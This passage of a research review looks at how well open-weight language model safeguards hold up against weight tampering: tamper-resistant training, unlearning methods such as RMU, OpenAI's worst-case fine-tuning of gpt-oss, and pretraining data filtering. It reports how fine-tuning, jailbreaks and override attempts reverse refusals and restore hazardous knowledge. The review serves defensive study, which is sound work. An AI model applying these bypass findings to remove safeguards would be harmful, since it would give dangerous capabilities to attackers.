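The rival methods lost most of their effect, while TAR kept scores close to guessing. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A second version, meant to protect refusals instead of hiding knowledge, was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

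Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that the attacker would spend only a small fraction of what it costs to train a model from scratch, since anyone with a larger budget could build their own. That seems reasonable. Their use of averages is a bigger problem, because an attacker needs only one method that works, and the researchers acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning worked better against TAR than others.

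### Running the same attack again

Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the attacks from the TAR paper using the published model and code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random details of training.

Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. In the reruns, all three raised it above 60% at least once. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so the first tests were accurate but limited. An attack that works one time in five will usually look like a failure in a single test, but someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

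Qi and colleagues also found that the test could understate the model's knowledge. The first public version of the TAR model scored about 25% on bare multiple-choice questions, which is what random guessing would score. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. The developers had meanwhile found a mistake in their training data and released a second version without this gap.

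But the second version had worse side effects. It often gave nonsense answers to harmless biology questions about as basic as "What is microbiology?". Compared with the original model, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 74% to about 5%, and its coding score fell from 55% to 21%. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology, answering 19% of them on one test, up from 4%.

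Qi and colleagues traced TAR's resistance to some attacks to a severe disturbance in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which could ruin the model. Attacks that got through those steps without ruining the model succeeded. This weakness closely resembles the one that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in the earlier approach.

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current one claims hundreds. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas outside testers put the best at several hundred. In their own tests, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's general knowledge score was about 18%, compared with 45% without TAR. (About eight points of that loss came from answers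 in the wrong format.)

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder or prevent accidental damage, but they want developers to make narrower claims about them, as the makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

### When the attacker trains for longer

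An attacker who has a model's weights has plenty of time to train it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) tested what happens if the attacker simply keeps training. The researchers applied six defences to four small open-weight models and ran each combination at three learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step. That made 72 runs on defended models, plus 12 on undefended ones for comparison.

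Within each run, they kept the harmful examples and the method fixed and went through the examples three times. At 21 points in the run, they scored from 0 to 1 how useful the model's answers were to someone making harmful requests, and measured how well it did on 600 ordinary questions.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. Results elsewhere were more mixed.

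| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Llama 2 gave the attacker a model that was more harmful and more capable than the one they had downloaded. On Qwen3, harmfulness rose but the model lost nearly half its capability, so the defence partly succeeded by leaving the attacker with a less capable model. VAA held throughout on Zephyr, but the defended model was already much less capable at release than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664. Nobody knows whether VAA would have survived a fourth pass or more.

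Zloczower and colleagues explain the failures by examining how fifteen recent defences work. Each makes narrow assumptions about what an attacker will do. Many protect the model against small changes to its weights or internal signals, and others simulate a short attack during training, as TAR does. A few scramble the model's internal representation of harmful material or make the model lose general ability as it improves at harmful tasks. Nothing maintains these protections after release, so enough further training can change the weights until the protections no longer work. The developer could simulate longer attacks, but the attacker sees the finished defence before choosing how long to train.

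This is plausible, but the curves can't confirm it because they don't show when the weights left the protected region. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Many of these defences therefore seem to have barely delayed the attack, even within the length of training their designers had planned for. The study ran each combination only once and didn't include TAR.

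Even a much better defence might not make the restrictions last much longer. If it made removing Kimi K2.5's refusals ten times as expensive, doing so would cost $5,000, and someone would still need to pay that only once.

### Assuming the safeguard will fail

OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to refuse harmful requests, but in its main safety test it assumed that attackers would remove the refusals. The company made the most dangerous version of the larger model that it could and measured that version's capabilities.

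*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who is technically expert, can collect specialised training data and can spend at least $1 million on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is about 2,000 times what the red-teamer spent on Kimi K2.5, because the aim was to add dangerous skills as well as remove refusals. OpenAI used its own best training methods. It first reduced refusals to nearly zero without loss of general ability, then trained one version on biology with web browsing and another on hacking challenges.

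The company compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that it had judged below its "High" level of capability. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

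Training on hacking barely improved the model's performance, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area.

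A result like this is more useful than a refusal rate because it doesn't depend on how long the refusals last. If even the worst version of a model can't do something dangerous, it matters much less that someone can strip its safeguards for $500. If that version can, the developer finds out in time to keep the weights private.

But the test shows only what one team achieved with the methods of the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and that more elaborate setups might have elicited more capability from the model. Attackers can keep trying newer methods for years, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if an attacker gets further than the team did.

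OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than open-weight models that people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing model scored about as well or better. The comparison was cautious because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so it probably underestimated the others. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that such comparisons are a flawed rule for deciding on releases, because small increases add up. If each new model is allowed to score three points higher than the best one available, ten releases can add 30 points.

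OpenAI invited outsiders to review its methods but not to repeat the experiment, later explaining that the fine-tuning took so many resources. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. The main gap was that OpenAI hadn't published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

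Even so, OpenAI did more than most developers. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested them with the safeguards removed.

In 2026, governments tested at least one powerful model, Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published its weights on schedule. UK AISI and CAISI assessed only its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They found that K3 was well behind the leading US models but better than any earlier open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 also helped to develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing. When a model doesn't refuse, testers can measure much of its ability without first training it to comply, though further training might increase that ability.

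### Stolen weights and fine-tuning services

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights effectively has an open-weight model. If they took the weights of Fable 5, they would also have Mythos 5, because the two products differ only in their safeguards.

A state that stole a model's weights might well keep them to itself, so the theft wouldn't immediately make the capability available to everyone, as open release would. The developer might also not know about it. The risk of theft is a good reason to run worst-case tests on hosted models too, because tests of the finished product mostly measure how well its safeguards work, and a thief doesn't have to use those safeguards.

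Fine-tuning services fall between hosted and open-weight models. Customers can sometimes get harmful examples past the company's screening by disguising them as ordinary ones, but the company can also change how the training works and repair the model afterwards.

Tamper resistance may be more useful when customers fine-tune a model through a company's service than on open-weight models, because the company can limit the amount of training and filter out most of the harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack that reflected these limits, using a short training run on mostly harmless data. With a defence called Booster tuned to resist this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Booster made almost no difference on either model against a full-strength attack.

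## Unlearning a capability after training

Refusal training and classifiers leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training meant to delete it. If unlearning worked completely, a jailbreak would uncover nothing dangerous, and someone who stole or downloaded the weights would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

Researchers first studied unlearning for privacy reasons. If a person asks a company to delete their data, the company may want to remove the data's influence on a model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the resulting model would be the same as one trained without the data. The aim with hazardous knowledge is similar, but a developer can't list every document that taught the model about virology, so it works from a sample of hazardous text and hopes the effect spreads to the rest of the subject.

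A model that had really unlearned a subject wouldn't need to refuse questions about it, because it would respond like somebody who had never studied it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this precise by asking whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and the training data had said so. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights won't differ in any predictable way between the two cases:

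I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the model's weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can't check this directly for a real model, so they look for signs that the knowledge is still there.

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. Researchers were still comparing new methods with the paper's unlearning method in late 2026. In the paper's conference version, the test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Tamirisa and colleagues used the benchmark to test TAR.

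Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the benchmark asked about neighbouring topics, such as research that comes before a hazardous step. They also removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues privately tested two models on the removed questions, and both scored about as well as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, though, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

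The unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), requires some text to forget and some to keep. Li and colleagues used research papers related to the benchmark questions as the biology text to forget, and relevant passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as the cybersecurity text to forget. The text to keep came from Wikipedia.

RMU then changes the activations that the model's layers produce as it reads. It looks for weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

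average over hazardous text of ‖a′ − c·u‖² + α · average over harmless text of ‖a′ − a‖²

Here a′ is the activations of the model being changed at one chosen layer, and a is the original model's activations at the same layer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) explains that u is a random direction that stays the same throughout training. The number c sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α sets how much weight to give to keeping harmless knowledge. The first term is small if hazardous text sends the activations to a distant, meaningless point, which gives the later layers little usable information. The second term is small if harmless text produces the same activations as in the original model.

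One version of the paper calls the method CUT and chooses the direction differently, by comparing the model's activations when a prompt describes the model as a novice with those when a prompt describes it as an expert. That version reports the following scores for two open-weight models. Random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
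|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Conversation (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

The version with a random direction does about as well. Outside researchers found that the published RMU model, based on Zephyr-7B, scored 29.9% on biosecurity and 57.1% on general knowledge.

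The general knowledge average hides how much worse the unlearned model did on introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues point out that training on Wikipedia text can't teach the model exactly where harmless knowledge ends and hazardous knowledge begins. They had also collected harmless biology and security text, but the method worked better without it, because training on material so similar to the hazardous text risked bringing back what the model had unlearned. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

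*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) describes another side effect, in which a single term from the forgotten material can make models unlearned this way misbehave on an otherwise harmless question.

### Whether the knowledge was deleted or hidden

The first results were promising. Simple readouts from inside the unlearned models did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. But that search used only one question from each subject. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that people with the weights could retrain the knowledge into the model.

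Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested RMU much harder in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They compared it with NPO, which trains a model to make hazardous answers less likely, and with refusal training on the same hazardous topics. They fine-tuned each model on just ten examples that contained none of the hazardous material, so that any hazardous knowledge it then showed would be recovered rather than newly taught.

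| Zephyr-7B with | Biosecurity score | After ten unrelated examples | After the best text-only attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.4% | – | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 53.9% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 49.7% |

Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand biosecurity questions, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. The RMU model regained about 92% of the points it had lost, compared with 80% for the refusal-trained model and 66% for the NPO model. On this test, RMU, which is meant to delete knowledge, was easier to reverse than refusal training, which only teaches the model to decline. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points.

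Deeb and Roger asked whether retraining a model on some of the facts it had unlearned would bring back others that can't be inferred from them. For example, the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one. They applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to a small Llama 3 model, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had removed those facts, the model would have to guess.

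On facts learned in pre-training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model got after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also earns some marks. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is 81% of the way from the 25% expected from guessing to the original score. Even allowing for guessing, most of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

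Two of the methods did much better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly beforehand, and recovery stayed below 35%. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pre-training, which would fit the wrappers that Jain and colleagues described. A method that passes a test on freshly taught facts may therefore fail on virology that a model learned in pre-training.

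The retraining test can't prove that knowledge is absent. If a method hid each fact in a different way, recovering some facts might not help recover the others. The test also doesn't work well for skills such as programming, which can't easily be split into unrelated facts.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge from a small Llama 3 model. They saved versions at different stages of training and tried 11 attacks on the resulting 65 models. Five attacks changed only the model's input text, and six changed its weights or activations.

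No method withstood every attack. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning reversed every method that left the model useful, and a single step raised the biosecurity score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted best, but the text its models produced was often not fluent. Judged by whether a little training restores a capability, these methods restricted the knowledge but did not remove it.

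### Why a low score doesn't prove absence

A model can score about 25% on WMDP either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has the knowledge but produces noise whenever the subject comes up. RMU models often do the latter, answering hazardous questions with gibberish, whereas a person who had never studied biology would still write coherently.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can relearn a capability quickly even after being trained to behave almost exactly like a model that never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English text alone, then trained the first to reproduce the second's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. The same thing happened with models that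 were meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

No quiz could have distinguished those two models, because their outputs didn't reveal the difference in their weights. Real quizzes are also far from perfect. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that people can draw out the same knowledge with many different phrasings or over several turns of conversation. It also criticises the usual check for side effects, the average score on MMLU, because only a small fraction of MMLU's questions cover subjects close to the forgotten ones. That average can stay high while a model becomes much less useful to a microbiologist.

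Refusals can also mislead testers. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reduced one small model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but lowered the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, but a tester who asked only open-ended questions might have concluded that it had forgotten the material.

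### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's outputs

In their Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the same English-only outputs. Training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The third model later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The first model had kept its old weights, which contained traces of Korean. The third model started without those traces, and the outputs it copied contained no Korean ability for it to learn.

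Developers don't usually have a model that never saw the hazardous material, but they can approximate one by unlearning. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each resulting model into a new student model. The students resisted retraining much better than the unlearned teachers did, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained without the forgotten material. The students' robustness depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU kept less of the wanted skill and removed less of the unwanted one than another method did, and its student was less robust.

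Training a fresh student costs nearly as much as starting over, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the weights only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the model starts from scratch. At values in between, the noise damages the whole model, and distillation then repairs the abilities that the teacher still shows. More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

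That saves money, but 60% to 80% of a $200 million training run would still be $120 million to $160 million. The percentages also come from models with about 100 million weights, and they are based on training steps, so they leave out the compute needed to run the teacher.

The test on WMDP was more realistic, but its results were less impressive. Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2, an open-weight model with about two billion weights, and a much milder reset. Their method made both RMU and a rival method more resistant to retraining on biology and cybersecurity. But it lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. They suspect that they stopped the repair too early, since it used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. A large developer could afford a longer repair, but this experiment doesn't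 show how well that would work.

Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to the cost. But this would protect only the smaller model, and the largest model is usually the most capable and the most dangerous.

### Where the best methods stood in 2026

Unlearning methods have become better at lowering scores on tests of hazardous knowledge with few side effects, but retraining still reverses many of these methods. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reached lower WMDP scores than RMU on both models tested, while preserving slightly more general knowledge. *BLADE* (2026) reports nearly perfect forgetting on a test about invented people, but the forgetting weakened when the method's developers retrained the model on the forgotten facts. This is discouraging because Deeb and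 Roger found that freshly taught facts, like those in this test, can be easier to delete.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The RMU model regained about 27 percentage points, and a newer variant regained 30. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour. Che and colleagues had found much the same with TAR.

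Some newer methods may do better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that the biosecurity score of a model unlearned with NPO rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the retraining data, and reports that its method prevented this recovery. The test used one small model, and Zloczower and colleagues' work on tamper resistance raises the question of whether the protection would last if the attacker kept training.

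Another approach is to look for weights that can change slightly without undoing the unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a report that this approach matched TAR's robustness without its compute-heavy simulated attacks. But when Lee and colleagues tested the approach against stronger retraining, its performance fell significantly.

More modest forgetting may last longer. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, found that fine-tuning typically restored the forgotten knowledge almost immediately. In a later comment on the report, one of the researchers described a more selective technique that lowered a model's WMDP score from 40% to 28% with very little side effect. The drop was very resistant to fine-tuning on material that revealed little about the forgotten facts, the kind of training that easily reversed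 RMU.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate parts of a model, called experts, that a developer can remove. Its premise is that later training undoes attempts to delete knowledge in place.

### Unlearning as one layer on a hosted model

Most of these failures required access to the weights, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for hosted models, so it may still be useful there even though it fails against retraining. Che and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison between attackers who can only send text and those who can change the model.

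| Llama 3 model with | Biosecurity score | After the best text-only attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

If a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among four options, a score of *s* means that it can answer about (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75 of the questions. The original model's score of 70% therefore means that it can answer six in ten, and the RMU model's 34% means about one in ten. After tampering, the RMU model can answer about four in ten. Text-only attackers got almost nothing from a model protected by Representation Rerouting, which, like RMU, interferes with the model's activations.

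That is good evidence for unlearning as an extra layer of protection. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers would extract much less hazardous information from the model. A novice may also find the remaining answers hard to use. When Łucki and colleagues' text-only attack made an RMU model respond normally again, the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident.

The table may not include the strongest attacks. Łucki and colleagues' text-only attack raised an RMU model's score to 53.9%, compared with 34% for the best one that Che and colleagues tried. The two groups used different models, and Łucki and colleagues designed their attack specifically for unlearning, using access to the model's weights that an ordinary customer wouldn't have. But Deeb and Roger cite other work in which people jailbroke RMU with handwritten prompts, even though it resisted many automated attacks. *Rethinking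 Benign Relearning* (2026) lists studies in which unlearned models revealed forgotten information after someone merely rephrased or translated the question.

A developer can get a more cautious estimate of how much capability a customer could recover by tampering with its own model before release. In Che and colleagues' tests, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best text-only attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private AISI attack on 60. If fine-tuning recovers little, a customer who can only send text will probably recover little too. For RMU, the estimate would be 57%, so a developer couldn't safely treat 34% as the limit.

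Knowledge seems harder to extract from a model trained to leave it out of its answers than from one told to act ignorant. *DUET* (2026) tested this with questions about Harry Potter. A hidden instruction to act ignorant cut a model's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but a simple attempt to override it brought the score back to 37.6. A model trained to imitate the instructed one scored 6.0, and the same attempt raised its score only to 7.3.

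Unlearning can also help companies that offer fine-tuning services, because they can apply it after a customer's training has finished. The customer may have added hazardous knowledge to the model or restored knowledge that had been removed, but can't train the model again after the company has removed that knowledge.

The main drawback of unlearning is that it makes the model less useful to customers who need the forgotten subject. A false positive from a classifier affects one request, whereas unlearning makes the model worse at virology for every user. Li and colleagues therefore suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. Unlike Fable and Mythos, the two versions would have different weights, and someone who stole the original would avoid the unlearning.

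If a hosted product includes web search, it still needs classifiers to check what the unlearned model finds and passes on.

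## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data before the model can learn from it, whereas unlearning is an attempt to delete knowledge that pre-training has already spread across the model's weights.

The developer has to choose what to leave out of the data before training, the most expensive stage of building the model. If the filter misses something, the developer can still add a classifier or try unlearning, but it can't filter the data again without repeating the training.

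### Choosing what to remove

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, based its definition of the hazard on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark and the 24,453 documents that go with it. A definition covering all of virology would be too broad, because it would include much of what a model needs to know about vaccines, and one covering only instructions for making a biological weapon would be too narrow, because a model could learn much of the same material from research papers.

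The next step is to find similar material among hundreds of millions of documents. Checking them all with a large model would take too much computing, so O'Brien and colleagues started with a word search. A language model picked out key terms from the 24,453 documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest, separating dangerous biology from documents that only shared some of its vocabulary, such as news reports about an outbreak. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

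Finally, the developer trains a model on the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of it so that their filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strong filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more specialist text. For the weak filter, they used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed to about 5%.

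They also had to improve the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models protected by Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals when hazardous material comes up. Filtering had little effect on scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

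Filtering and unlearning differed most clearly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology.

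An attacker could still easily afford ten thousand steps of fine-tuning, which took about 17 hours on two chips and would cost $170 at $5 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. That seems right for secret or unwritten knowledge, but it is less convincing for published research, which remains in libraries and on the web after a developer filters it out of the training data.

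The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. The addition gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch with and without it. The filtered model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

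(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Filtering did not significantly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, prose, and harmless chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model already scored so close to chance that the experiment gives little evidence of how much hazardous knowledge a capable model would lose through filtering. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

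Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier, and their results show how hard it is to choose a filter. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, given written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they scanned everything with a small fine-tuned classifier and tried Sonnet as a second check on what it flagged. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the trained model's score on hazardous questions, but with the second check, filtering slightly raised it. They suspect that the cause was their accuracy test, which used documents written by an AI model instead of real web pages. A developer might not discover a mistake like this until it had trained a model on the filtered data.

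### Filtering words instead of documents

When a long, useful document contains one hazardous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents has to either keep the paragraph or discard the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict them.

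The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing. The token-filtered model scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It became slightly worse at biology but lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

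Rathi and Radford found that token filtering helped a model learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject, despite the worry that a model may need to know about a danger to recognise and refuse it. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused about twice as many as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. Recognising that a subject is unfamiliar may be enough. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

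Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical documents, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. In a model with about a billion weights, this multiplied the amount of medical text needed to undo the filtering by 20, with little loss of general ability. The same idea had tended to damage the whole model when used for unlearning. Ordinary training may repair that damage when the two kinds of step alternate from the start.

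### Putting hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

All of these filters make mistakes, and the model learns from whatever they miss. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting the model learn the hazardous material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards.

Gradient routing blocks some of the changes that training would normally make to the weights, depending on the text. In its simplest form:

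new weight = old weight − η · m · g

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change that would improve the model's predictions, η sets the step size, and m is 1 or 0. For ordinary text, m is 1 for the general weights. For virology text, m is 0 for the general weights and 1 for a small reserved group, so only the reserved group changes. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

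A developer could filter out any virology text it can label, so the method is useful only if it also works on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found that it does, and call the effect absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something about viruses, they help predict unlabelled virology text too. The general weights then have fewer errors to correct on that text, so they learn less from it. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal signals. Unlabelled related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position.

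They then tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights, labelling only 20 tokens, including "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the reserved weights also damaged the model's general ability, so they trained it a little on ordinary text to repair the damage. They then briefly retrained it on two hazardous documents. Afterwards, its prediction error was still 0.18 above the original level on hazardous biology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

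Working with Anthropic, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Their version, selective gradient masking, blocks changes to the weights directly, as in the formula above. The 2024 version blocked signals between parts of the network, which let more of the unwanted knowledge reach the general weights. The new version also switches off the reserved weights when the model trains on text known to be harmless, so that the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight.

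To measure how well this handles missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, then tried to remove the Spanish. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the general weights. With filtering, the unlabelled text would have had its full effect. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in that comparison had only 64 million weights.

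A more realistic test involved removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, this model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5% more computation to match the general ability of a model trained on unfiltered data.

### One training run, sixteen models

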